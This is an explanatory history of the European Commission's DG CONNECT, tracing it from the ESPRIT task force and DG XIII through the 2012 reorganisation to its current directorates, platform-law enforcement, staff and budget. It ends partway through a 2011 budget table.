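# DG CONNECT: the European Commission's digital department, from DG INFSO to the AI Office

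## What a directorate-general is, and how DG INFSO came about

The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) is the European Commission department that deals with telecoms, media, data, online platforms, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. The Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, proposes EU laws, runs spending programmes and polices compliance with EU rules. The department has had its present name since 1 July 2012. Before then it was DG INFSO, the Directorate-General for Information Society and Media, and until 1999 it was DG XIII. It grew partly out of a small team that the Commission set up in the early 1980s to pay rival computer companies to do research together.

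### How a directorate-general works

Political authority in the European Commission lies with the college, made up of the president and the other commissioners. Under *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), which contains the current rules of procedure, commissioners take part in decisions on an equal footing, adopt them by a majority of all members and share responsibility for the outcome. A commissioner for digital policy therefore cannot issue a proposal for a law alone, even if their own staff wrote all of it. The president allocates subjects among the commissioners, sends each one a mission letter at the start of the term, and may change the allocation later.

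The Commission's staff work in departments called directorates-general (DGs). Each is run by a director-general, who answers to a commissioner. Each DG has several directorates, each with a letter and a director, and these contain units, the smallest permanent teams with their own head. Unit A.2, for example, belongs to Directorate A.

When the Commission wants a new telecoms law, officials in the responsible department write a draft and send it to every other department with a legitimate interest. Those departments normally have at least ten working days to answer, and silence counts as agreement. The Legal Service also checks the text. The college of commissioners then adopts the draft, either at a weekly meeting or by a written procedure, in which the draft is adopted if no commissioner stops it before a deadline. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers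 sit, begin to amend it only after the college has adopted it.

Spending decisions go through fewer steps than legislation. The director-general is responsible for the department's share of the EU budget and must certify each year that the spending was legal. The college can delegate routine decisions to the director-general, who can delegate some of them further, so a head of unit may sign the award of a research grant. Enforcement is closer to lawmaking because officials gather the evidence and prepare the decision, but politically important decisions go to the college.

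No department has a permanent claim to a subject. Directors-general arrange their own staff within an organisation chart that the college adopts, and the chart usually changes with a new Commission. Bion reported in *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* that the second von der Leyen Commission, which took office in December 2024, moved responsibility for implementing InvestEU, an investment programme, out of the economic and financial affairs department. Commissioners and departments each have a portfolio of policies, laws and programmes, but these portfolios do not match one to one. A commissioner's portfolio can cover two departments or only part of one.

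The president can also bypass the departments and set up a task force with people from several of them. DG CONNECT began in roughly this way.

### The task force and ESPRIT

At the start of the 1980s, no single department looked after computing and telecoms. In a paper on its own computer systems, the European Commission (1982) listed a director in DG III, the industry department, who handled telecommunications, data processing, transport and public contracts. DG XIII had a director for information management.

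Etienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry and, from 1981, also for science and technology, led the push. According to Guzzetti's *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (1995), which the Commission published, Davignon first sounded out research directors at the main European electronics companies in 1979 and got little encouragement. In February 1980 the Commission decided to invite senior executives from ten companies instead. Their interest persuaded Davignon to create the Information Technologies Task Force, inside the Commission but independent of its existing departments. The companies had made this independence a condition because they doubted that the Brussels bureaucracy could run an ambitious programme in such a fast-moving industry.

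By the end of 1981 the group had grown to twelve companies, including Siemens, Philips, Olivetti, Thomson and ICL. These "Big Twelve" wrote to Davignon that European firms held only 10% of the world market and less than 40% of the European market. The Commission responded with ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology. Governments had reasons to resist, but as Guzzetti points out, the Commission had based the programme on the aims of their national champions, so a minister could hardly reject it without refusing to support the country's largest electronics firm.

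In December 1982 the Council approved a one-year pilot with 11.5 million ECU of Community money (the ECU was the accounting unit before the euro), which the participants matched. Michel Carpentier, a French official who had come from the Commission's energy department, led the team. Guzzetti counts 145 proposals in response to the first call, while 30 jours d'Europe's *Technologies de l'information* (1983) gives more than 200, with a total cost of 580 million ECU against a budget of 23 million. Both put the number of selected projects at 36.

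The first full phase of ESPRIT, from 1984 to 1988, received 750 million ECU from the Community. Each year the Commission drafted a work programme for five areas, from microelectronics to factory automation, while a committee of two representatives per member state monitored the process. The Commission then published open calls for proposals. According to *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*, published by CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, a project needed at least two independent industrial partners from two member states, and the Community normally paid half the cost. About one proposal in five received funding.

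The research had to be "precompetitive", a loosely defined term that in practice meant work far enough from a saleable product that rivals would agree to share it. The label also reassured governments that feared a Commission takeover of industrial policy, and it kept the projects from falling under the treaty's ban on agreements that restrict competition.

ESPRIT was popular, but it is less clear whether it worked. A review board in 1985 found the task force effective, but slow to sign contracts and make payments, and said it required too much paperwork. Critics objected that the programme moved the power of the national champions to the European level. The Big Twelve took part in 70% of the pilot projects, although their weight fell in the second phase. Guzzetti concedes that more than a decade after the launch, much of the statistical evidence showed that the industry was not much more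 competitive than before. Defenders reasonably blamed the small budget, since the whole first phase came to about 6% of what the Community's industry invested in information technology research. ESPRIT clearly did get companies to work together across borders and give the Commission a team that knew how to run such a programme.

### DG XIII takes on two jobs

In 1986 the task force merged into DG XIII. The older department seemed an odd match, because it was based in Luxembourg and its task was to spread and exploit the results of other people's research, as CORDIS's *Restructuring of DG XII and DG XIII* describes. The merged department kept the number XIII, but its director-general was Carpentier, from the task force, and its name became Telecommunications, Information Industries and Innovation, which reflected its new ambitions.

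In telecoms, the Commission dealt more with public authorities than with companies, because national post and telecommunications administrations controlled the networks. Each had its own standards and often its own favoured suppliers. Part of the Commission's approach was to fund research. RACE, a research programme for advanced communications, began in 1985 with a pilot of 32 projects and a budget of about 40 million ECU, half of it from the Community. For the first full phase, the Commission requested 800 million ECU and the Council allowed 550 million.

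The Commission's other instrument was law. In June 1987 it published *Towards a Dynamic European Economy*, a Green Paper (a consultation document that prepares legislation) on the common market for telecoms services and equipment. Its foreword called for "competitive market structures" to match the United States and Japan. Regulation here meant deciding who could connect what to a network, and on what terms. The Commission wanted common standards for terminals, so that a telephone or modem approved for one country could be sold in another, and it backed the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which opened in 1988. It also wanted all countries to adopt the same digital system when they converted their networks, and the old restrictions on the whole sector to end by 1998.

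So the same department was paying telecoms operators to do research together and preparing laws that would expose them to competition. Both jobs were meant to help create a European market large enough for European firms. But funding officials need willing applicants and try to keep consortia together, while regulators must be ready to impose terms that powerful operators do not want.

The research side had grown fastest, and this growth prompted the next reorganisation. Between 1980 and 1992 the Community's annual research funding rose from 280 million to 2,500 million ECU, and the departments had added staff without rethinking their structure. On 15 July 1992 the Commission decided to restructure both DG XIII and DG XII, the general science department. DG XIII gave up its old name that October, and its new organisation chart became official on 24 May 1993 under the title Telecommunications,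 Information Market and Exploitation of Research.

Under the new chart, ESPRIT moved from DG XIII to DG III, now simply called Industry, along with standardisation and some work on data exchange networks, according to CORDIS's *Revised DG XIII and DG III organigrammes*. This left computing research with DG III and communications with DG XIII. The split was less sharp because one commissioner, Martin Bangemann, was responsible for both departments, as CORDIS's *Commission Vice President Bangemann visits DG XIII Luxembourg* noted that April.

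Even without ESPRIT, both jobs remained. Unit A-1 handled the regulation of network access, satellites, mobile communications and frequencies. Unit B-4, in the neighbouring directorate for advanced communications technologies, also covered mobile communications. Other directorates covered computer networks for health, transport and distance learning, the market for electronic information, and innovation. There was also a unit for postal services.

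### From a number to a name

The 1993 division lasted about as long as the research programmes that followed it. The EU groups its research spending into multiannual framework programmes, and when the Fifth began, DG XIII took the still longer title "Information Society: Telecommunications, Markets, Technologies – Innovation and Exploitation of Research". CORDIS's *DG XIII takes new official name* describes the DG's main task as a research programme on the "user-friendly information society". The programme covered services for citizens, electronic commerce, multimedia content and the underlying technologies.

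The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 25 January 1999* (1999) set aside €3.6 billion for the Information Society Technologies programme until the end of 2002. This was nearly five times the Community's contribution to the first full phase of ESPRIT, without adjusting for inflation. George Metakides directed the programme, according to CORDIS's *Details of the Information Society Technologies programme of the Fifth Framework Programme*. He had led information technology research in DG III in 1993, so DG XIII had evidently regained the work it lost with ESPRIT.

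The long title lasted only a few months. On 9 July 1999 Romano Prodi, the incoming president of the Commission, announced that departments would have names instead of numbers. CORDIS's *New Commission will see innovation policy strengthened* called the change largely symbolic and a help to outsiders. That seems right for the names alone, but the transfers that came with them were more substantial. Prodi's plan merged the industry department, the department for small enterprises and DG XIII's innovation directorate into a new enterprise department. The rest of DG XIII, except its postal unit, became the Information Society department. Erkki Liikanen, a Finnish social democrat, took charge of both departments.

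The European Commission's *Directorates-General and Services of the Commission (September 1999)* (1999) lists DG Enterprise and DG Information Society separately, although Taylor (1999), writing in the newspaper *European Voice*, described Liikanen's domain as a single enterprise and information society directorate-general. Taylor was either describing an early version of the plan or confusing the portfolio with the department. Taylor also reports that the postal unit went to the internal market department because that department's new commissioner, Frits Bolkestein, had asked for it. He wanted to revive a postal liberalisation law that Bangemann had shelved under pressure. A change of commissioner could therefore decide where a unit sat and what happened to the law it was working on.

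DG Enterprise formally came into force on 1 January 2000 and took in the innovation directorate. CORDIS's *Enterprise Directorate-General* quotes an official there as saying that "innovation is above all a matter for enterprise", since the obstacles were often finance or intellectual property rather than technology. The directorate had been the remaining part most like the pre-1986 DG XIII, whose task was to get research results into use. DG Information Society kept research funding and telecoms regulation, the two jobs that had come together after the merger.

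### Media in 2005, the Digital Agenda in 2010

Prodi's reorganisation combined education and culture in one new department, according to Eurofound's *Commission president presents new team*. Its commissioner, Viviane Reding of Luxembourg, was also responsible for media. When José Manuel Barroso's first Commission took office in November 2004, Reding became commissioner for Information Society and Media. In 2005 the Information Society department added media to its name and became DG INFSO.

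There was a practical case for the move. Cable television companies had begun to sell internet access and telephone calls, and telecoms operators could offer video. EUbusiness' *Media policies in the EU* explains that the EU had regulated both industries' services under a single regime since 2003. The rules on what broadcasters could show and how much advertising they could carry remained in a separate law, the Television without Frontiers directive, which was due for revision. Responsibility for that directive, and for audiovisual policy generally, clearly came to the department in 2005.

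Accounts differ on when DG INFSO or its successor, DG CONNECT, first ran the MEDIA programme, which pays for training, development and distribution in European film and television. One common account says the education and culture department ran it, with an executive agency (a separate EU body that manages grants for Commission departments), until DG CONNECT took over in 2014. Others say it came to DG INFSO with Reding in 2005. The 2014 transfer certainly happened. WordDisk's *Media Programme* cites a headline from the film news site Cineuropa, "Creative Europe's MEDIA moves to DG Connect", which cannot refer to 2005 because neither Creative Europe nor a department called DG CONNECT existed then. But the programme could also have been in DG INFSO earlier. Most likely, it came to DG INFSO with audiovisual policy in 2005, returned to education and culture under the 2010 Commission, and moved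 again in 2014, while the broadcasting rules stayed where they were.

Reding's term made the department's regulatory work far more visible to the public. The best-known result was the 2007 law that capped what mobile operators could charge customers for calls abroad. Reding also tried and failed to create a single European telecoms market authority. Industrial policy still had to be coordinated across the old boundary with DG III. EARSC's *Fostering competitiveness Europe's ICT industry* (2006) describes a task force on the competitiveness of the computing and telecoms industry, chaired jointly by the director-general of Enterprise and Industry and Fabio Colasanti, the director-general of Information Society and Media. Colasanti knew both departments, having become head of DG Enterprise when it opened in 2000.

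In February 2010 Reding moved to the justice portfolio and Neelie Kroes, until then the competition commissioner, became commissioner for the Digital Agenda. Although the portfolio had a new title, the department kept the name DG INFSO until the reorganisation of July 2012.

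## The 2012 reorganisation: what changed besides the name

The Commission can rename a department without moving any of its teams. It can also reorganise a department's internal divisions, which gives officials different colleagues and managers but leaves the department's overall work unchanged. A department's powers change only when the college of commissioners moves a subject from one department to another, or when a new EU law gives the Commission more to decide. DG XIII lost powers in 1993, when ESPRIT went to the industry department.

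DG INFSO became DG CONNECT in July 2012 with a substantially redrawn organisation chart, but there is no sign that its powers changed. By contrast, the Directorate-General for Regional Policy became the Directorate-General for Regional and Urban Policy on 1 October 2012 because its role now included coordinating urban issues, according to Agence Europe's *New name for DG Regio* (2012).

### The announcement and its reasons

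Robert Madelin, the British official who led the reorganisation, had taken over DG INFSO on 1 April 2010, when Fabio Colasanti retired. Agence Europe (2010) reported that he had run the health and consumer department since January 2004 and had been a director in the trade department before that. He led the digital department until September 2015.

The Commission announced the change on 25 April 2012, to take effect on 1 July. According to *The Commission changes*, a notice from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the aim was to prepare the department for the next ten years. It was meant to be more flexible and less fragmented, with fewer managers and better links between policy and research.

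Madelin said that the new name "better represents the range of topics where we are active", and that the new structure would bring the department's work closer to the EU's main policies for the decade. Groboljsek (2012), in *A new name for DG INFSO (Information Society and Media)*, reproduced his statement together with the new mission statement. The mission was to use digital technologies to create jobs and growth, to provide better goods and services, and to build on the "greater empowerment" they can bring. The department would do this in five ways:

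- supporting research and innovation
- fostering creativity through a "data value-chain" in which anyone can share knowledge
- promoting the use of digital goods and services, including cloud computing
- making those services more secure, and giving people the skills and confidence to use them
- working with partners around the world for an open internet

The mission statement does not mention telecoms regulation or the enforcement of any law, although the regulators had a whole directorate to themselves. Three years earlier, EUbusiness' *Information Society and Media DG* (2009) had described a department that defined and applied the rules for communications and audiovisual technologies, with an emphasis on competition.

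Madelin's other reason was Horizon 2020, the EU research programme due to replace the Seventh Framework Programme in 2014. The VPH Institute's *Changes in DG INFSO as of 1st July 2012* (2012), written for researchers in computer modelling of the human body, called the future programme one of the main reference points for the new structure, and the organisation chart supports this.

### The nine directorates

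A draft chart from the European Commission (2012), dated 17 April, eight days before the announcement, shows nine directorates with 44 units. Internal audit and a new "knowledge sharing" team were separate units outside the directorates. Madelin had two deputies, one acting, and a group of advisers on subjects from open data to radio spectrum. There were also four task forces, two due to end in December 2013 and two a year later, which gave some substance to the promise of flexibility.

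The Commission also published a description of every unit's tasks. This list, the European Commission's *Who we are and what we do*, shows that three directorates mainly paid for research:

- **Directorate A, Components and Systems,** covered hardware and the systems built on it. Its photonics unit funded work on light-based technologies and was preparing a partnership with industry. Another unit was setting up a joint technology initiative for electronics, an arrangement in which public bodies and companies fund research together. The robotics unit was also here.
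- **Directorate C, Excellence in Science,** supported research further from the market. One unit funded exploratory projects in "future and emerging technologies", and another managed "flagships", very large research efforts meant to run for ten years or more.
- **Directorate E, Net Futures,** looked beyond the existing internet. Unit E.1 funded research on wireless, optical and satellite networks, while E.2 combined software research with writing a European strategy for cloud computing.

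Directorate B, Electronic Communications Networks and Services, handled telecoms regulation. Unit B.1 checked whether member states applied EU telecoms rules and was responsible for starting legal proceedings against 14 of them. It was also planning a law to make high-speed broadband cheaper to build. B.2 dealt with customer issues such as roaming charges, switching between providers and net neutrality (the principle that operators should treat all internet traffic alike). B.3 examined the measures national regulators proposed for their own markets and could intervene against them. The other two units worked on radio spectrum and on investment in broadband.

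Directorates G and H had more varied work. Directorate G, Media and Data, enforced the audiovisual rules, funded research on games and simulation, supported the digital library Europeana, and worked on the law on reusing public sector information. Directorate H, Sustainable and Secure Society, applied digital technology to areas such as health care, ageing and energy use. Its trust and security unit developed policy and supported research on network security and online privacy.

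The remaining three directorates served the rest of the department. Directorate D, Cooperation, handled relations with other countries, the other EU institutions and the public. It included a new unit for "stakeholders", whose aim was to "engage the unengaged". Directorate F, Coordination, oversaw the Digital Agenda and the department's research programmes. Its unit F.4 collected data on the digital economy under Lucilla Sioli, who later headed the AI Office. Directorate R, Support, managed staff, finance, computer systems and compliance.

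These directorates divided the lead roles along the lines of Horizon 2020. Each of the programme's three main parts had its own lead directorate: C for excellent science, A for industrial technologies and H for challenges facing society. Directorate F led on the programme as a whole. The department had arranged much of its staff around the programme 18 months before it started.

### How far the draft held, and what it replaced

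The draft was provisional in places. It showed no head for the unit responsible for media rules, and several managers were only acting. But later documents match it closely. *ICT in the LEIT Priority of HORIZON 2020* (Skordas, 2013), a November 2013 presentation, still lists Skordas as head of the photonics unit, the post he had in the draft.

The draft called unit B.1 "Regulatory Coordination & Business", but the European Commission's *Notice of Vacancy* for a post starting in early 2013 called it "Regulatory Coordination and Markets", the draft's title for B.3. Both documents listed the same head of unit, and the notice still described a "particular focus on businesses". The units may have changed names in the meantime, but a copying error in the notice seems more likely.

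The European Commission's *Cabinet of Ms Neelie Kroes Vice-President for Digital Agenda*, an undated staff list for the commissioner's private office, is the best guide to the old structure. It shows which adviser followed which part of DG INFSO, and so gives the subjects of most of the old directorates. Comparing those subjects with the 2012 chart shows roughly what moved.

| Subject | Directorate in DG INFSO | Directorate in DG CONNECT |
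|---|---|---|
| Telecoms regulation | B | B |
| Research on components and systems | G | A |
| Cognitive systems | E | A |
| Digital content | E | G |
| Audiovisual and media policy | A | G |
| Network and information security | A | H |
| International relations | A | D |
| Emerging technologies and research infrastructure | F | C |
| Converged networks and services | D | E |
| Health and other social uses | H | H |
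| Evaluation and economic analysis | C | F |

Most subjects stayed together under a new directorate letter. But the old Directorate A broke up, and its work on media, security and international relations went to three different places. The old Directorate E also split, with cognitive systems joining the hardware researchers and digital content joining media. Below directorate level, more stayed the same than the new titles suggest. The VPH Institute noted that "ICT for Health" had become "Health & Well-being" but kept its number, H.1, and its head.

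It is harder to tell whether the department became less fragmented or had fewer managers. The old directorates were lettered A to H, R and S, and the new ones A to H and R, so the department lost at most one directorate. Any real reduction must have come from merging units. The staff list does not include all the old units, so it does not show how many disappeared.

All the substantive tasks on the 2012 list were in fields that DG INFSO already covered. It had been responsible for telecoms rules since the days of DG XIII and for audiovisual rules since 2005. New powers came from legislation, as usual, rather than from the reorganisation. For example, the department expected a new roaming regulation in June 2012 and planned to follow it with detailed rules on the separate sale of roaming services. One of the task forces was handling eIDAS, a proposed law on electronic identification and signatures.

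### Did research and policy come together?

After the reorganisation, some units combined research with policy or legal work. The best example is unit G.1, which applied the audiovisual rules and worked on policy and research for connected television, where broadcasts and internet video share a screen. G.3 funded research on data while preparing and implementing the law on public sector information. In Directorate H, the health unit combined research with policy and legislation, and the security unit combined research with policy. The break-up of the old Directorate A made some of this possible by putting officials who worked on media and security law alongside people who funded research.

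Telecoms was the main exception, because Directorate B regulated existing networks while Directorate E funded research on future ones. The officials who managed radio spectrum therefore reported to a different director from those who funded new wireless technology. The reorganisation kept this old division between DG XIII's two jobs. Directorates A and C wrote strategies for their fields but still dealt mainly with research.

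The location of the finance teams shows the same divide. Directorates A, C, E, G and H each had an "administration and finance" unit to handle contracts and payments for projects, but Directorate B did not.

Geography also limited the mixing. Directorate G combined law and research most fully on paper, but the chart places its director and four of its five units in Luxembourg, and the fifth in Brussels. That fifth unit, G.1, was responsible for media rules, and its staff enforced the broadcasting rules. The Brussels finance team of Directorate A handled G.1's administration, while the Luxembourg finance team of Directorate G did the same for the robotics unit, which belonged to A.

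The argument for combining research funding with regulation is that officials who fund research learn early what a technology can do, which should help them write better rules for it. The Commission's 2012 documents present closer links between the two as a gain in efficiency and do not mention the old tension between funding companies and regulating them. Unit 02, the knowledge-sharing team, had the task of finding "synergy" between research, policy and regulation.

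### The disputed cuts and outsourcing

Claims that large staff cuts were to follow the reorganisation began as predictions and have no clear source. One common version adds that a substantial part of the old department's work would go to outside bodies from 1 January 2013. Another puts the cuts in 2014.

The promise of fewer managers may have encouraged the story of staff cuts, but a head of unit who becomes an adviser stops being a manager and keeps a job. The 2012 chart had room for such moves, with nine advisers who each had their own subject and two more who ran task forces. None of the documents that accompanied the announcement includes a target for job cuts. That does not rule out cuts, because the Commission settles staff numbers through its annual budget and would not normally put them in an organisation chart. Proving the claim would take headcounts from before and after 2012 on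 the same basis, adjusted for work that moved into or out of the department.

Outsourcing is easier to test because the spending is documented. When a director-general cannot fully vouch for some of the department's spending, the annual activity report must include a "reservation", a formal warning that names the programme and estimates the sum at risk. The European Commission (2014) listed these reservations in an annex to its report on management in 2013. DG CONNECT had entered a reservation on €1,533 million of spending under the Seventh Framework Programme, with an estimated €31.8 million, or about 2%, at risk. Only the general research department had a larger sum under reservation for that programme, at €3,664 million.

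In 2013, DG CONNECT itself was still responsible for over €1.5 billion of research money, although much of the work had supposedly moved elsewhere. In the same annex, the Research Executive Agency has its own entries for the space, security and small-firm research that other departments had outsourced to it, while digital research appears only under DG CONNECT. The annex covers only programmes with a reservation, so smaller transfers could be missing, but the figures do not fit a wholesale handover in January 2013.

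Some outsourcing came later, when the Commission set up the Innovation and Networks Executive Agency on 31 December 2013 to run parts of Horizon 2020 and the Connecting Europe Facility, a fund for transport, energy and digital infrastructure. In 2012 DG CONNECT's broadband unit was trying to secure money from that fund, and its public services unit was preparing the digital part. Other departments were handing over work too. A Commission list of internal audits from the period includes a letter to several departments about delegating new tasks to executive agencies. This suggests that the outsourcing was part of a general policy of moving grant management out of departments as the new spending programmes began in 2014, rather than a result of turning DG INFSO into DG CONNECT.

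## The department today: directorates, portfolio, staff and budget

DG CONNECT has ten directorates, one more than in 2012. Its enforcement work has changed the most. In 2012 it pursued member states that failed to apply telecoms or broadcasting rules, whereas three of its directorates now deal directly with companies that may have broken EU law.

Roberto Viola, an Italian official, has been director-general since 2015. He was still in the post on 1 October 2026, when Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc* quoted him on the need for fibre networks. He answers to Henna Virkkunen of Finland, executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy since December 2024.

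Besides DG CONNECT, Virkkunen's portfolio includes DG Digital Services, a department with a confusingly similar name and its own director-general, Veronica Gaffey. According to the European Commission's *Digital Services*, that department provides the Commission's staff with digital tools. It does not write or enforce the rules for technology companies.

### The ten directorates

The table follows the organisation chart of 1 January 2026. The European Commission's official page for the department, *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, lists a newer chart dated 1 July 2026, so some posts may have new holders, especially the two with acting directors.

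| Directorate | Director | Main laws and programmes | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, AI Office | Lucilla Sioli | AI Act | Enforcement, policy, support for AI development |
| B, Digital Decade and Connectivity | Kamila Kloc | Telecoms code, Digital Decade targets for 2030 | Policy, enforcement towards member states |
| C, Enabling and Emerging Technologies | Kilian Gross | Chips Act, supercomputing and quantum programmes | Funding, policy |
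| D, Online Platforms Economy | Rita Wezenbeek | Digital Markets Act, Digital Services Act | Enforcement |
| E, Future Networks | Thibaut Kleiner | Research on mobile networks, cloud computing and connected devices | Funding, policy |
| F, Online Platforms Society | Prabhat Agarwal (acting) | Digital Services Act | Enforcement |
| G, Data | Yvo Volman | Data Act, shared data spaces | Policy, funding |
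| H, Cybersecurity and Trust | Christiane Kirketerp de Viron (acting) | NIS2 Directive, Cyber Resilience Act, digital identity rules | Policy, funding |
| I, Media Policy | Giuseppe Abbamonte | Audiovisual and copyright law, MEDIA programme | Policy, funding |
| R, Resources and Support | Anne Montagnon | None of its own | Staff, finance and project support |

Directorate B still handles telecoms. It drafts the rules, checks that member states apply them and follows the digital parts of their recovery plans. In January 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, which would replace the telecoms code of 2018. The code is a directive, so each member state had to write it into national law, while the new act would be a regulation and apply directly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would also amend the EU's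 net neutrality rules and its directive on privacy in electronic communications.

Research on future networks remains in a separate directorate, E, as in 2012. Directorates B and E both work on radio spectrum. B writes the legislation and makes sure that member states use the frequencies efficiently, while E considers how to use spectrum strategically for new mobile systems.

Directorate H has changed more. Security was only one of its subjects in 2012, but it now works on security and digital identity. Its tasks include the protection of submarine cables and an action plan against hostile drones. It also oversees the cybersecurity agency ENISA.

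### How the structure changed after 2012

DG CONNECT's portfolio first changed when Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission took office in November 2014 and the copyright unit moved there from the internal market department. The MEDIA programme also joined it that year. DG CONNECT could now write the rules for broadcasters, propose copyright law and pay for film distribution, all of which Directorate I does today.

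A new organisation chart took effect on 1 July 2016, about nine months after Viola took over. *Reorganisation of DG CNCT as from 1 July 2016*, a notice for researchers in smart systems, referred readers to new mission statements for directorates and units. The old Directorate G, Media and Data, split into Directorate G for data and Directorate I for media. The network research directorate became Future Networks. All three directorates have kept their names and letters through every later reorganisation.

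DG CONNECT first gained power over individual technology companies through two 2022 laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Both make the Commission the enforcer for the largest companies, whereas earlier digital laws had mostly left enforcement to national authorities. The department therefore needed investigators and set up a directorate for platform policy and enforcement.

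On 1 July 2025 the department split that directorate in two, one for the economic side of platforms (now D) and one for their effects on society (now F). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams* that the aim was to strengthen the teams for platforms, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. Bertuzzi also mentioned a new "director general role for cybersecurity", presumably a deputy director-general, since a department has only one director-general and Viola kept that job.

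### Enforcing the platform laws

The DSA deals with platforms' effects on their users and on society. The Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and national authorities supervise most of the others. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them.

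A case usually starts with a request for information. If officials suspect a breach, the Commission can open formal proceedings and then send the company preliminary findings. The company can see the file and reply. It can also offer binding commitments, which may end the case. Otherwise the Commission can decide that the company has broken the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It imposed the first such fine in December 2025, €120 million on X, over the design of X's blue checkmark, its advertising archive and its limits on researchers' access to data.

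The DMA is closer to competition law. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above rivals' products on its platform. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated offence. In April 2025 the Commission issued the first two fines under this law. It fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from freely directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their personal data for advertising.

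DG CONNECT shares responsibility for the DMA with the competition department, whose organisation chart of 1 September 2026 lists Linsey McCallum as deputy director-general for "antitrust & regulation of digital platforms" (European Commission, 2026). The competition department answers to a different executive vice-president, Teresa Ribera, so a DMA case involves two departments and two commissioners, and neither department can settle it alone. The arrangement is useful because it combines competition officials' decades of experience with dominant companies and DG CONNECT's knowledge of the technology and related laws.

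Directorates D and F divide enforcement of the DSA between them. D concentrates on markets and F on social risks, but one service can raise both kinds of problem. For example, a shopping platform may sell unsafe products and also use a design that children find hard to leave. The two directorates recruit together. In a list of openings from May 2026, the European Commission (2026) advertised for national experts to work on the DSA in "CNECT D & F" for an initial two years.

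Virkkunen is responsible for both enforcing these laws and simplifying them. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement* presents both as part of a single annual progress report. Combining the two roles makes sense to the extent that enforcers are the first to notice which rules do not work, but it also gives companies under investigation a reason to lobby her for a change in the law.

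### How many people work there

DG CONNECT reportedly had 828 staff in 2020, 789 in 2023 and 852 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from the Commission's "Key figures" sheet of 23 April 2025, and the other two are less certain. If all three are right and count the same categories of staff, the department lost 39 staff between 2020 and 2023 and then gained 63 (8%) by 2025. That growth would fit the arrival of the platform laws and the AI Act.

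The totals should include more than career officials. The European Commission's *Commission staff* gives a figure of around 33,000 "permanent and contract employees" for the whole institution, of which DG CONNECT would be about 2.6%. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Total Commission staff* (2021) breaks down an earlier Commission-wide total, 32,791 in October 2020:

- 42.8% were administrators, the grade of most policy officers and lawyers
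- 26.4% were assistants
- 22.7% were contract agents
- 8.2% were others, such as special advisers and local staff

Department totals probably use the same categories, but DG CONNECT's own mix may differ. This breakdown excludes seconded national experts, like those who joined the search for DSA staff, and employees of the executive agencies that manage many of the department's grants. The headcount of 852 therefore understates how many people work on its programmes and laws.

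These figures do not show whether the 2012 reorganisation led to staff cuts, because the Commission's data series starts in 2016 and its quarterly bulletins, which break down staff by department, go back only to 2018.

Enforcement now takes up a large part of the workforce. In June 2025, Virkkunen told the European Parliament in *Answer for question E-001868/25* (2025) that the Commission had published two recruitment calls and aimed to reach 202 full-time equivalents by the end of that year, apparently for the DSA. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Together these would make up about two-fifths of the 2025 total, a large share for jobs that hardly existed in the department five years earlier. The comparison is rough because it combines a target with a headcount from a different date, and much of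 the AI Office's work is not enforcement.

Further changes could come from outside the department. Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission’s civil service as a case of institutional adaptation* (November 2026) describes a review of the whole Commission administration, led by budget commissioner Piotr Serafin and due by the end of the year. The review aims to make the institution more agile.

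### Where the money goes

DG CONNECT's budget has no single figure because the department is responsible for money in different ways. Administrative spending covers salaries, offices and travel. Most of this money comes from the EU's general budget, but the largest platforms also pay an annual fee for their own supervision under the DSA. These fees partly protect enforcement from competition with other spending. The law limits each company's fee to 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income.

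The department spends some programme money itself. Its officials publish the call, organise the selection of projects, sign the contracts and make the payments, much as the task force did for ESPRIT.

DG CONNECT entrusts other programme money to separate bodies. The Health and Digital Executive Agency, which opened in 2021, manages the grants for much of the department's research and deployment funding. Joint undertakings are more independent because they are partnerships in which the EU, industry and often national governments agree a programme and share the costs. There is one for supercomputers, one for chips and one for mobile networks. The mobile network partnership, the Smart Networks and Services Joint Undertaking (SNS JU), publishes its own annual activity report.

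The Digital Europe Programme, which funds the use of technology rather than research, relies on several of these arrangements. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is €8.16 billion, an average of nearly €1.2 billion a year. *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025), the Commission's interim evaluation, calls this budget "relatively modest" for the programme's goals. The money goes to six areas: supercomputing; cloud, data and AI; cybersecurity; advanced skills; the wider use of digital technology; and semiconductors.

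The clearest result is in supercomputing. When the programme began, no EU-funded machine was among the world's ten fastest. By June 2025, JUPITER, which the programme helped to fund, was fourth. The evaluation also lists €3.7 billion of investment in pilot lines, where companies can test new chip designs and production methods. That sum probably includes national contributions, because it would otherwise be almost half of the programme's budget.

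By the end of 2024 the programme had trained over 20,700 people in specialised digital subjects, and its network of more than 150 innovation hubs had served over 54,600 companies. Users valued the hubs' services at €8,000 to €15,300 per organisation. Many people used the programme, but users' own valuations are weak evidence that European industry became more competitive. Defenders of ESPRIT also had difficulty showing an effect on competitiveness. The evaluation put the EU's share of the world semiconductor market at 10% at the start of the programme. Forty years earlier, the Big Twelve had given the same figure for European firms' share of the world information technology market.

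### Comparing 2011 with 2025

DG INFSO's last full year, 2011, is a useful baseline for comparison over time. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2012)436* (2012) reproduces the EU's accounts for that year, with a line for the policy area "Information society and media". The department used about €1.5 billion of €1.7 billion in payments. The accounts also include commitments, which are legal promises to spend, such as signed grants, and may be paid out over several years.

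| 2011, € million | Originally adopted | Finally available | Used |
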